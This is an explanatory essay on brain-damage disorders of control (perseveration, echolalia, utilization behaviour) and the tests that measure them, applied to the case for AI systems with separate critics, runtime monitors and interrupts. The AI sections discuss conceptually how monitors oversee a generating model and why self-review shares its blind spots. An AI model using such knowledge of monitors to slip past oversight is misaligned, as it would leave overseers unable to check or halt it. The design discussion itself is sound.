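# Perseveration, Echolalia and Executive Control: What Brain Damage Suggests for AI Systems with Separate Monitors

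## Background: producing behaviour and controlling it

The Hayling sentence completion test is a short spoken test for people with a brain injury, such as a stroke or tumour. It has two parts of 15 sentences, each missing its last word. In part one, the examiner reads out "The captain stayed with the sinking..." and the person finishes the sentence sensibly, with "ship". In part two, the person must finish a sentence like this one with an unrelated word, such as "table".

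In part one, the person only has to produce a response. Part two is harder because the sentence automatically brings "ship" to mind, and the person has to hold that word back, which psychologists call response suppression, and find another. Burgess and Shallice (1996), in *Response suppression, initiation and strategy following frontal lobe lesions*, gave both parts to 91 patients and found that scores on one part were unrelated to scores on the other, a first hint that producing a response and suppressing one are different abilities.

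Some people with brain damage speak and act readily but cannot stop, switch or correct what they are doing. They may keep giving the same answer after the question has changed (perseveration) or repeat what another person has said (echolalia). These cases now figure in an argument that AI systems that generate text or actions need a separate part to check and halt them.

### Three tests

Examiners score the Hayling test on speed and on the words people give. Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*, set out the scoring for part two. If the sentence is "The dough was put in the hot...", then "oven" is a failure, "bread" is a partial failure because it still relates to the sentence, and "table" is correct because it is unrelated. Healthy people often get through part two by naming objects they can see in the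 room, which saves them searching for an unrelated word. A poor score can therefore mean that a person failed to hold a word back or never found such a strategy. Cipolotti, Healy and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, suspect that some of their patients lacked a strategy.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948, measures how well a person switches from one rule to another. The examiner lays out four key cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their figures, and the person matches as many as 128 more cards to them. The examiner doesn't explain the matching rule and says only whether each match is "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning, for example from colour to shape. Most people notice the run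 of "incorrect" answers and try something else. An error that still follows the old rule is called a perseverative error.

Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, gave this test to patients before and after surgeons removed part of the brain, often to treat epilepsy. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) reports her figures. Patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, the dorsolateral region, worked through an average of 3.3 rules before the operation and 1.4 after it. Patients who lost tissue towards the back of the brain averaged 4.5 before and 4.6 after. The frontal patients had normal IQs, so a general loss of intelligence does not explain the result.

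In the Stroop test, a person sees the name of one colour printed in ink of another and must name the ink colour. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, timed 100 students. They took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words, an increase of 74 percent. Another group of students read the words instead, and the conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words. The difference between the two tasks seems to come from practice. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect* (2015), describes an experiment in which people learned over several days to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. As they practised, the shapes began to interfere with naming the ink colour.

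Clinicians often use the Stroop test to measure suppression, but Moore and colleagues doubt that it does. A person can look at a single letter and name its colour without starting to read the word, so there is no response to suppress. It is harder to avoid the response in the Hayling test, because a listener can hardly help understanding the sentence.

### The frontal lobes, executive function and dissociation

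The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead, at the front of both halves of the brain. Their rearmost strip controls movement. Researchers most often connect the much larger area in front of it, the prefrontal cortex, with executive function, the abilities that direct other abilities towards a goal, such as planning, switching, holding back a response and checking. Researchers have long disputed whether executive function is one ability or several. In *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, Friedman and Robbins (2021) take a middle position. They describe one component common to the most studied tasks and two more specific ones, one for switching and one for updating working memory (the small store of information that a person keeps in mind while using it).

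Executive function does not correspond exactly to the frontal lobes. Nyhus and Barceló (2009) reviewed four decades of studies in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions* and concluded that the card test in its usual form does not distinguish frontal damage from damage elsewhere. In one of those studies, the test classified only 62 percent of patients correctly. In another, patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory, made more perseverative errors than the frontal patients did. Failing the card test shows that a person has trouble with something the test demands, but it is weak evidence about where the damage is.

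To test whether two abilities are separate, clinicians look for a dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares the other. A single dissociation may only reflect a difference in difficulty. If a patient passes part one of the Hayling test and fails part two, part two may simply be harder, and any damage may affect the harder task first. A double dissociation, in which other patients show the reverse pattern, answers this objection because the same task cannot be the harder one both times.

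Milner's patients are an example, again in Kolb's account. She asked them to write as many words as they could that began with a given letter, and she also tested their memory for verbal material. Patients with left frontal removals averaged 35.4 words and 18.9 on the memory test. Patients with left temporal removals averaged 57.6 words but only 12.4 on the memory test.

Researchers usually conclude from a double dissociation that the two abilities depend on at least partly independent systems, but how independent is disputed. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023), the classical reading of double dissociations rests on the assumption that the mind consists of modules, parts that each do their own job without relying on the rest, and critics have long attacked that assumption. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites work on artificial neural networks that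 show double dissociations despite having no separable components in the strong sense. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two abilities can fail separately, but much weaker evidence that the brain has a distinct part for each.

### Norman and Shallice's theory

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice developed the best-known theory of how control relates to the production of behaviour. Norman wanted to explain slips, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office, while Shallice wanted to understand the odd behaviour of some patients with frontal damage. Their paper *Attention to Action* (1980) proposed that two mechanisms govern action, one laid over the other.

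The lower mechanism handles routine behaviour by selecting among learned action patterns, or schemas, for things like braking or filling a kettle. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when a larger plan includes it (the schema for driving activates those for steering and braking) and when the surroundings match its trigger, as a red light does for braking. Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental processes inhibit one another, and a schema takes control of behaviour once its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling. Once selected, a schema keeps running, even if its activation falls, until it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs, or is actively switched off.

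The upper mechanism is the supervisory system. It watches what is going on and adds activation to some schemas or takes it away from others. It does not choose an action and it does not carry one out; it tilts the competition, and the competition still decides. Norman and Shallice thought people need it in five kinds of situation:

- planning or making a decision
- putting right something that has gone wrong
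- doing something new or poorly learned
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

Part two of the Hayling test falls into the last category. Supervision is slow and deals with one thing at a time, which is why skilled performers do worse when they attend to every movement.

Everyday slips fit the theory well. Norman and Shallice retell the case of a man who went to the garage to drive to work but put on his gardening boots instead. Seeing the boots had triggered a familiar routine while his attention was elsewhere. One of the two researchers had decided not to take another bite of a rich cake, but ate it when his attention lapsed for a moment.

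The theory also predicts that if the supervisory system is damaged, the lower mechanism will go on working alone. If one schema is much stronger than the others, it will be selected repeatedly, and the person will perseverate. If several are about equally strong, whatever the person happens to notice will determine which is selected, and the person will be distractible. Clinicians see both symptoms in patients with frontal damage. This supports the theory, because it explains two seemingly opposite symptoms by a single fault.

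Norman and Shallice's account of stopping is less well known, and it matters for machines. They argued that a person must start another action to counter a movement and stop it, so stopping has to win the competition like any other action and is as hard as starting. They made an exception for movements stopped by something outside the person.

The 1980 version of the theory specified the supervisory system's outputs but gave few details of how the system arrives at them. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, recount that critics therefore accused the theory of assuming a homunculus, a little person in the head who does the controlling that the theory is supposed to explain. Shallice and his colleague Paul Burgess responded by dividing the system into eight processes, including setting goals, monitoring whether the current schema is working,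 and rejecting it if it is not.

Fox and colleagues apply the divided version to card sorting. A person who has found the rule expects to hear "correct". Monitoring then means comparing the feedback with that expectation, and an unexpected "incorrect" is evidence against the rule. A patient may keep using the old rule because they never formed this expectation, or because its violation had no effect. Another may notice the error but still be unable to abandon a rule that has worked so often. All three failures are scored as perseverative errors.

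### Language models and the parts that engineers add to them

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

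Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token is almost always chosen, and raising the temperature makes less likely tokens more probable. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The captain stayed with the sinking", nearly all the probability will fall on "ship".

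For a language model, an instruction to give an unrelated word is more text in front of the sentence. If the model has been trained to follow such instructions, that text moves probability from "ship" to words like "table" within the same network that would otherwise have produced "ship". Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, where they can catch and revise a mistake, but the same network writes both the mistake and the correction. A model normally stops by producing a special end marker, which competes with every other token. This is close to Norman and Shallice's view that stopping, for people, is one more action to select. Otherwise, the surrounding program can cut the text off, for instance at a length limit.

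Before modern language models, Fox and colleagues defined an agent in AI as an entity, usually software, that reacts to events in an environment and acts purposefully towards goals. A language model becomes an agent when a program puts it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command. A mistake in this loop can delete a file or send a payment, and later text does not undo it.

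The model that produces the text or the actions is the generator. Engineers add three kinds of part to control it.

A critic is a model or process that judges the generator's output so that it can be revised, ranked or rejected. An editor who sends back a draft with corrections does this job.

A runtime monitor watches the generator while it works and raises an alarm or blocks an output. The simplest kind of monitor, such as a smoke detector, runs all the time and reacts to a single sign of trouble.

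An interrupt is a mechanism that halts a generator or agent in the middle of a task, like the red stop button on an escalator. A person or a monitor has to decide when to press the button, because the button itself detects nothing, and pressing it is useful only if the escalator stops.

None of these works exactly like the supervisory system, which biases the competition between actions before one wins. A critic usually judges a draft that already exists. An interrupt comes from outside, and Norman and Shallice distinguish that case from the ordinary way people stop. The nearest equivalent of their bias would be a component that changes the token probabilities before the program samples from them.

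The question is whether the clinical separation between producing behaviour and controlling it gives a reason to build AI systems with separate controlling parts. The answer depends largely on what "separate" means. A critic can be a different model with different training, or the generator run a second time with an instruction to look for errors. Both are separate steps in a program, but only the different model has its own weights. If training left the generator with a blind spot, the same blind spot is likely to affect its review of its own work.

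## Perseveration: its kinds and their causes

Perseveration is the unintended repetition or continuation of a response, activity or rule after it has stopped being appropriate. Clinicians use the word for several kinds of behaviour. Norman and Shallice traced perseveration to a damaged supervisory system, but at least one kind seems to have a different cause, so a patient who perseverates is not necessarily an example of production without control.

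Neisser introduced the term "perseveration" in 1895. According to Lamar and Libon's *Perseveration* (2018), he thought that a single unidentified fault lay behind disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia (loss of language after brain damage). Ten years later, Liepmann divided perseveration into three types. In the tonic type, a person shakes someone's hand and then can't let go. In the clonic type, a person who has been drawing circles can't stop drawing them. In the intentional type, a person answers a new question with the response to an earlier one. Researchers have since proposed many other schemes, and *We Move or Are We Moved?*, a review of semivoluntary movements, notes that they still don't agree on one.

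### Sandson and Albert's three kinds

Many clinicians now divide perseveration into the three kinds that Sandson and Albert proposed in 1984: stuck-in-set, recurrent and continuous. Sandson and Albert argued that the three look different, arise from different faults and follow damage to different parts of the brain.

In stuck-in-set perseveration, a person keeps to a category or a way of doing things after the task has moved on. The standard example is a patient who goes on sorting cards by colour after the rule has changed to shape. Kolb describes a woman with frontal damage who was asked to draw as many doodles as she could in five minutes, without drawing pictures of anything. After several minutes she had made four drawings, all much alike. When the examiner encouraged her to draw something else, she drew three stick figures, which broke the rule against pictures. Sandson and Albert attributed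 this kind of perseveration to a failure of executive function after frontal damage, and Norman and Shallice would explain it in a similar way.

Recurrent perseveration is the return of an earlier response after a gap, often with correct answers in between. *Perseveration happens!* (Buckingham, 2007) describes a man, DW, whose stroke had damaged his left temporal lobe. DW understood speech well but struggled to find words and to repeat them. When shown a picture of a barbershop, he said that a man was cutting "paper", and then "pepper". When asked to repeat "pencil", he said "paper" twice. He also said "pepper" when shown a picture of a toothbrush. His attention seemed normal, and these words surprised him.

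Sandson and Albert thought that recurrent perseveration happens when the memory trace of an earlier response stays abnormally active. They linked it to damage at the back of the left hemisphere, well away from the frontal lobes. It is common in aphasia. Corbett, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2007), in *The use of cueing to alleviate recurrent verbal perseverations*, cite a study in which patients did three verbal tasks. Among those with Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with poor comprehension), 83 percent perseverated at least once, compared with 50 percent of those with Broca's aphasia (halting, effortful speech) and 38 percent of those whose main problem was finding words. Healthy people also perseverate, in about 4 percent of their responses on neuropsychological tests.

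In continuous perseveration, a person prolongs or repeats a movement without a break, as Liepmann's patients did when they kept drawing circles. Sandson and Albert attributed this to a fault in motor output and found it most often after damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help control movement.

*Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* (Niki, Maruyama and colleagues, 2014) describes a possible case. After surgeons removed a tumour from the right side of her brain, a 37-year-old woman drew a person with seven fingers on one hand and six on the other. Before the operation she had drawn five on each. Eight of 15 patients with similar operations drew extra fingers. Niki and colleagues considered calling this continuous perseveration, but the patients did not perseverate in speech or most other tasks, and a fault in attention to the body may explain the drawings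 better.

The kinds of perseveration correspond less neatly to particular areas of brain damage than the 1984 scheme suggests. Niki and colleagues also summarise a later paper by Sandson and Albert, which associated stuck-in-set perseveration with Parkinson's disease and continuous perseveration with damage to the right hemisphere. It again linked recurrent perseveration with aphasia. So a person like DW can perseverate persistently without known frontal damage, and perseveration by itself does not show that executive function has failed.

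### One mechanism or several

Goldberg and Tucker had proposed a different scheme in 1979, based on drawings by patients with frontal damage. They distinguished four levels of perseveration:

- repeating a single movement, such as going round and round a circle
- carrying a piece of one drawing over into the next
- carrying over a general property, such as whether a figure is open or closed
- carrying over a whole activity, such as writing when the task is now to draw

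Goldberg and Tucker attributed the different kinds of perseveration to one fault, a difficulty in moving from one mental state to the next, and argued that its form depended on the level at which the fault occurred. Sandson and Albert's three kinds have three separate causes. The disagreement matters for treatment because a treatment for a single underlying fault should help with every kind of perseveration, while separate faults may each need their own.

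One way to test this is to see whether people who make many errors of one kind also make many of another. Researchers did so with 77 patients with disease below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They took two measures each of recurrent perseveration, stuck-in-set perseveration and intrusions (responses that don't belong to the task, such as recalling a word that was not on the list). They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of scores that rise and fall together.

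The six measures formed two components, one made up of stuck-in-set errors and intrusions and the other of recurrent perseverations. When the researchers allowed the two components to correlate, the correlation was only −0.05. The stuck-in-set component was related to most of the other tests the patients took, including tests of executive function and memory, while the recurrent component was related to none of them. Patients who showed continuous perseveration on a drawing test tended to score high on the stuck-in-set component but not on the recurrent one.

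This supports Sandson and Albert's view that recurrent perseveration is distinct, but it gives less support for separating the other two kinds, which tended to occur in the same people. Stuck-in-set errors may not be a specific sign of executive trouble, since they went along with poor performance in general. Goldberg and Tucker could reply that one mechanism can fail at one level and work at another, so the errors need not correlate. That reply is hard to refute, but the single-mechanism account then predicts little about which errors occur together. The study is also limited because continuous perseveration was too rare on the other tests to analyse, and patients with subcortical disease may not be typical of people with aphasia or frontal damage.

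### A lingering word against a weak new one

When a person names a series of pictures, each new picture activates its name while the names of earlier pictures are still partly active. Recurrent perseveration happens when an old word is more active than the new one. Some researchers think the old word is too active, either because it fades too slowly or because it escapes the inhibition that normally follows its use. Cohen and Dehaene argued in 1998 that the old word may be fading normally, and that the problem can be that damage has left the new word too weakly activated to exceed it.

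An example with invented numbers shows why one error can't settle the matter. Suppose the word "comb" has an activation of 80 when a person says it, and this normally falls by half by the next picture. That picture, a key, normally gives the word "key" an activation of 60. The person says whichever word is more active.

| Speaker | "comb" | "key" | Word spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 60 | "key" |
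| Old word fades slowly (keeps seven-eighths) | 70 | 60 | "comb" |
| New signal is weak | 40 | 30 | "comb" |

Both patients make the same error by the same margin of 10. Nothing in the example suppresses old words, so the error does not come from a failed inhibitor. A failed inhibitor could produce it too, if healthy speakers actively pushed "comb" down from 70 to 40 and a patient could not. (The probabilities in a language model also depend only on the differences between scores, so a repeated token is equally ambiguous.)

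A longer run of pictures distinguishes the two patients. If the key had come one picture later, "comb" would have fallen to about 61 in the patient whose old words fade slowly, and would still just have won. In the patient with the weak signal, it would have fallen to 20 and lost to 30. A patient whose words fade slowly should therefore repeat words from further back in the sequence. Corbett and colleagues report that, in Cohen and Dehaene's work, the chance of a perseveration fell exponentially with the number of pictures since the patient had last said the word. That looked like fairly normal decay, so Cohen and Dehaene favoured a weak new signal as the explanation.

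Corbett and colleagues tested the idea of competition on LS, a 71-year-old retired mechanic who had had a stroke. He spoke fluently but understood little, and perseverated on many tasks. They asked him to repeat, read or name the same 64 words.

| Task | Correct | Perseverations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word at once | 96% | 0% |
| Repeating it after ten seconds of counting | 72% | 27% |
| Reading it aloud | 22% | 38% |
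| Naming a picture of it | 8% | 39% |

His perseverations disappeared when someone had just said the word he needed. When he was naming pictures, hearing the first sound of the word raised his accuracy from 2 to 28 percent. In another experiment, hearing sentences like "I ate my dinner with a knife and..." before seeing a fork raised his accuracy from 2 to 24 percent and cut the share of his errors that were perseverations from 40 to 19 percent.

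These results are good evidence for competition, but they don't show whether the old word was too strong or the new one too weak. In the example, adding 15 to "key" would correct both patients' errors. Some other results don't fit the theory well. Common words should be easier to activate than rare ones, and a slower pace should give old words more time to fade, but neither reduced LS's perseveration. Corbett and colleagues suspect that his tendency to perseverate was too strong for such small changes to matter.

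The lack of an effect of pace may have another explanation. *Temporal characteristics of semantic perseverations induced by blocked-cyclic picture naming* (2009) reports that waiting five seconds between pictures instead of one did not reliably change how far back perseverations came from. Recent words still returned more often than older ones. The researchers concluded that an old word becomes less likely to return because naming related pictures interferes with it, and that time alone does little. In their view, a person learns a little each time they name a picture, which makes that word slightly easier to produce next time.

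Other evidence favours the explanation that an old word stays active too long. In *Timing of implicit processes in aphasia*, researchers recorded electrical brain activity while people with aphasia saw words flashed too briefly to notice. The words stayed active abnormally long, which the researchers linked to weak inhibition. They acknowledge that a lot of earlier work found instead that activation was slow to start or quick to fade. Both faults may occur in one person. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* suggests that in Wernicke's aphasia, repeating an item may help at first by activating a concept the patient couldn't reach, but then interfere as competing concepts become too active.

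DW kept saying "paper" and words like it in sessions spread over about six months, which lingering activation can hardly explain in full. Researchers who studied two people with jargon aphasia, in which speech is fluent but hard to understand, proposed a second mechanism for such errors. A person who cannot find the right word may fall back on a default set of sounds.

LS's case also complicates the division between recurrent and stuck-in-set perseveration. His stroke had damaged frontal as well as parietal and occipital areas, and he did not complete any rule on the card-sorting test. Corbett and colleagues think he still knew the words but had lost control over which meanings became active. If so, his recurrent perseverations were partly an executive failure. The control he lacked resembles the supervisory system's bias, and a critic that checked his words afterwards would not have supplied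 it.

### Milner's card sorters and the frontal lobes

The best-known evidence that stuck-in-set perseveration comes from frontal damage is Milner's 1963 card-sorting study. Nyhus and Barceló list her groups as 25 patients with dorsolateral frontal damage, 8 with damage to the underside of the frontal lobe and the temporal lobe, 14 with parietal damage and 46 with temporal damage.

The dorsolateral patients worked through fewer than half as many rules after surgery as before. Kolb reports that their average errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2. Patients with damage further back improved, from 39.8 errors to 31.0, as one might expect on a second attempt. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobe and the temporal lobe hardly changed, going from 24.7 errors to 27.6 and from 5.3 rules to 4.9. The effect therefore depended on which part of the frontal lobe was damaged. The groups differed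 in perseverative errors but not in other errors, and Milner concluded that the dorsolateral patients were stuck on old rules, not simply distracted. Some frontal patients could even say what they ought to be doing.

To check whether the dorsolateral patients did worse because they had lost more tissue, Milner compared the five with the smallest dorsolateral removals with the twelve patients who had the largest removals elsewhere. The dorsolateral patients still did worse, according to *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, a student summary of her paper by Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres.

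Other researchers did not always find the same pattern. Nyhus and Barceló point out that an earlier study by Teuber and colleagues (1951) found more errors in men with war wounds at the back of the brain than in men with frontal wounds. That study received little attention because it did not fit Milner's interpretation. Drewe (1974) did find more perseverative errors after frontal damage, but the patients who completed the fewest rules had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, not the dorsolateral region.

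Anderson, Damasio and colleagues (1991), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Performance as a Measure of Frontal Lobe Damage*, used brain scans to locate the damage in 91 patients and found no significant difference in test scores between patients with frontal damage and those without. Some patients with extensive frontal damage did well, and some with no frontal damage failed.

In Demakis's (2003) meta-analysis of 42 studies, which Nyhus and Barceló cite, the 644 frontal patients on average completed fewer rules and made more perseverative errors than the 705 non-frontal patients. This is compatible with the results of Anderson and colleagues, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap a great deal.

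Treating all frontal patients as one group may also hide a real effect. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, tested 35 patients with frontal damage and 11 with damage elsewhere. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral area or the upper part of the frontal lobes' inner surface made more perseverative errors, but those with damage to the lower part of the inner surface did not.

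Damage outside the frontal lobes can affect card sorting because the task requires a person to see the figures properly, keep the current rule in mind and remember what the examiner said about the last card. Someone who forgets that the examiner said "incorrect" may go back to the old rule even if they have no trouble switching.

### What a perseverative error measures

A person who makes a clear perseverative error may be repeating either the old rule or just the last movement. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, separated the two in healthy students, who sorted cards on a computer by pressing one of four buttons. After each choice, the screen showed them whether to repeat the rule or switch.

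Students who failed to switch were repeating the rule rather than the movement. Suppose a student has just sorted by colour and sees "switch". Sorting by colour again means pressing the same button if the next card has the same colour as the last, and a different button if it doesn't. If the students had been repeating only the movement, they would have made this mistake only when the button was the same, but they made it more often when the button was different.

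Kopp and colleagues tested whether inhibition explains the lower error rate with the same button. The message to switch might suppress whatever the student had just chosen, making it harder to choose again. They shuffled the positions of the key cards on every trial for 40 students, so the same key card could call for a different button, and the same button could select a different key card. Errors fell only when both the card and the button were repeated, whereas suppression of either one should have reduced errors when that one alone was repeated.

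Kopp and colleagues therefore rejected the inhibition account. They propose that students remember the outcome of a particular choice, here that picking a certain card with a certain button led to "switch". This memory helps them act on their goal rather than out of habit when the same choice comes up again, but it helps less when the choice looks different, so they are more likely to follow the old rule.

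The students were healthy, knew the three possible rules and had been told to expect changes. Their occasional errors may have little in common with those of a patient who sorts by colour through most of the pack. Still, the experiment shows that perseverative errors can depend on what a person has learned from feedback, so a high count of them is not a direct measure of weak response suppression.

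## Echolalia and other responses triggered by the surroundings

Perseveration is the repetition of one's own response, while echolalia is the repetition of words or sentences that another person has just said or said earlier. Both differ from palilalia, in which people repeat words they have just spoken themselves, and from verbal automatisms, which are fixed expressions that come out whatever the person is trying to say. Knowing what the person is repeating and what triggered it helps to tell these apart.

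| Behaviour | What the person repeats | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echolalia | Someone else's words | Hearing them, or a later reminder of them | Asked "Are you tired?", the person says "Are you tired?" |
| Perseveration | Their own earlier response | A new question or task | After naming a comb, the person calls a key "comb" |
| Palilalia | Words they have just said | Saying them | "I'd like some tea, some tea, some tea" |
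| Verbal automatism | The same expression every time | Any attempt to speak | The person answers every question with "tan, tan" |

Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient of the nineteenth-century surgeon Paul Broca, always answered "Tan, tan", according to Scientific American's *The man who couldn't speak and how he revolutionized psychology*. For less clear cases, *Perseveration and Other Repetitive Verbal Behaviors* (Christman, Boutsen and Buckingham, 2004) also recommends looking at how fluently a person speaks and how many different expressions they can use. One person can show several kinds of repetition. *Language as a Threat* describes a retired mathematics professor who, after a stroke, understood almost nothing she heard. She often echoed, perseverated and used ready-made expressions, and she could still sing songs she knew well.

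### Types of echolalia

Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso (2017) arrange the types of echolalia by severity in *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*. In ambient echolalia, people repeat remarks addressed to others. For example, they might repeat a doctor's question to a nurse about the time. In automatic echolalia, people repeat word for word what someone says to them, but not what others say to each other, so they still register who the speaker is talking to.

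In mitigated echolalia, patients change what they heard when they repeat it. One man who heard "My cousin eats apples" replied "apple, your cousin eats apples". Changing "my" to "your" takes some grasp of who is speaking. A few bilingual patients echo in another language, answering "What time is it?" with "Quelle heure est-il?", which they could not do by copying sounds.

Researchers use the term "echoing approval" inconsistently. In the 2017 review, both it and "ambient echolalia" refer to echoes of remarks meant for other people. In a later study by the same research group, it refers to replies that agree and disagree at once, such as answering "Are you tired?" with "Yes, I'm not tired!"

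### A repetition system without its brake

The usual explanation for severe echolalia is disinhibition. The areas that let a listener repeat speech lie mostly around the Sylvian fissure, a deep groove on the side of the brain. Berthier and colleagues describe a wider network, including parts of the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia, that acts as a "brake" on inappropriate repetition. If damage disables the brake but spares the repetition system, the person echoes. Berthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, induced involuntary imitation in healthy people.

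The classic case of spared repetition is a woman whom Geschwind, Quadfasel and Segarra described in 1968. Carbon monoxide poisoning had destroyed most of her cortex on both sides, but not the main speech areas or the fibres connecting them. Whitaker reports in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization* that she never started a conversation, answered a question or showed that she understood what people said. Yet she repeated their words clearly, and finished songs and proverbs when someone gave her the first line. When someone said "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies". She even learned songs from the radio that were written after she became ill.

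Geschwind and his colleagues called this "isolation of the speech area", because the surviving areas could take in and produce speech but had lost their connections to the rest of the cortex. Her speech still showed some understanding. She could complete common phrases and make some other distinctions but failed at others, and Geschwind (1974) concluded from this that comprehension is not a single ability.

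The case is good evidence that the ability to repeat, complete and even learn strings of words can survive the loss of nearly all conversation. It is weaker evidence that echolalia comes from a loss of inhibition. The patient had lost tissue in the basal ganglia, which are part of the proposed inhibitory system, but she had lost so much else that she may have had no reply of her own to give. Without a competing reply, a person can echo what she hears even if inhibition is intact. Recurrent perseveration is ambiguous in the same way.

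The same doubt remains when the injury is smaller. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man whose stroke had spared the speech areas. He could repeat whole sentences fluently and would unpredictably start parroting the examiner, but he too said almost nothing of his own.

The location of the damage does not settle the question. *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression* notes that sparse speech and poor comprehension with preserved repetition can follow damage in many places, including the speech areas. In some patients, the right hemisphere seems to do the repeating. Berthier and colleagues cite a patient with left-hemisphere damage whose echolalia stopped when doctors injected a sedative that briefly disabled the right hemisphere. This is compatible with the disinhibition account, since a repetition system in the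 right hemisphere could also be disinhibited. The account less easily explains why only a small proportion of people with severe aphasia after extensive left-hemisphere damage develop echolalia.

### Utilization behaviour

Objects can trigger actions much as speech triggers echolalia. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described this in patients with frontal damage and called it utilization behaviour. He would move an object such as a glass into view and bring it to the patient's hand without explanation. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it, but these patients used it. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), such patients notice no conflict between their actions and their intentions, and say they wanted to do what they did.

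Lhermitte then watched two patients with damage to one frontal lobe in everyday places, including a lecture room, a garden and a gift shop. In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986), he wrote that they behaved "as though implicit in the environment was an order to respond". When he described his home as a museum, they studied the furniture and commented on each picture. He called this wider pattern environmental dependency syndrome.

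Lhermitte thought that frontal damage released the parietal lobes from inhibition. Shallice and colleagues instead explained the behaviour with Norman and Shallice's theory, in which the sight of scissors activates the schema for cutting, and without the supervisory system nothing holds that schema back. They also recognised that a patient who is handed an object may take this as an invitation to use it, so for *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989) they left objects nearby while a patient with damage to both frontal lobes did other tasks. He still used them, most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during listening and speaking tasks than during looking and moving tasks. This fits the theory well, because a patient whose hands are busy already has an active schema that competes with the one the object activates.

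Other results fit less well. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a 2011 study of 60 patients by Besnard and colleagues. No patient used objects that merely lay nearby, and only 3 of the 30 with frontal damage used objects when the examiner followed Lhermitte's procedure. Frontal patients who depended on their surroundings did no worse than the others on executive tests, except that they were slower on the Stroop test. Besnard and colleagues suggested that these patients misread the examiner's intentions, taking an object or a gesture as a request.

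In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues compared the two explanations in 32 people with a dementia that shrinks the frontal lobes and changes personality. Five used objects and 13 imitated the examiner's gestures. Poor card sorting and difficulty judging other people's intentions both predicted imitation, so each explanation may be partly right. No test predicted the use of objects, but five cases are too few to reveal much.

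When the examiner told these patients to stop, all five who used objects did so, and only one of them began again after a short interval. All 13 imitators also stopped, but eight of them began again.

### Two patients who could not stop echoing

*Barely Able to Speak, Can't Stop Echoing* (Berthier, Hoet and colleagues, 2021) describes two people who echoed persistently but did not show utilization behaviour with common objects. Both had progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease that impairs balance and eye movements and can affect speech. The man, aged 71, had to stand up and move his right hand to start talking. The woman, aged 73, did not start conversations, but she described aloud what people in the room were doing and gave long monologues at night. Both had dynamic aphasia, which makes it hard to produce speech of one's own but largely spares repetition and naming.

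During a standard aphasia test, the man produced 19 mitigated echoes and 16 automatic ones, and the woman produced 54 mitigated echoes and 3 automatic ones. Each also gave one self-contradictory reply like "Yes, I'm not tired!" Neither echoed remarks meant for other people.

The researchers gave both patients the Hayling test. They then repeated part two, which calls for an unrelated word, but this time gave the patients three strategies to use. The patients could name an object in the room, read out a number from a sheet of paper, or read out a word from the same sheet.

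| Task (15 sentences each) | Man: correct | Woman: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Part one | 13 | 15 |
| Part two | 0 | 0 |
| Part two, naming an object | 9 | 1 |
| Part two, reading a number | 14 | 1 |
| Part two, reading a word | 11 | 4 |

The man's scores suggest that much of his difficulty was in finding another response. When he could see a number, he could usually say it instead of the obvious word. But he was slow. His correct answers averaged 4.6 seconds with numbers and 18.5 seconds with objects, compared with 1.7 seconds in part one.

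The woman had the same numbers and words in front of her but failed even after repeated explanations. That looks more like a failure to suppress a response, but she may also have lost track of the instructions. She scored 21 out of 30 on a general test of mental function, compared with the man's 28.

Neither patient had lost all ability to hold back a response. Both got full marks on a short go/no-go test, in which a person taps after one signal and keeps still after another. Their difficulty may have been specific to speech, or the tapping test may have been too easy to reveal a broader problem.

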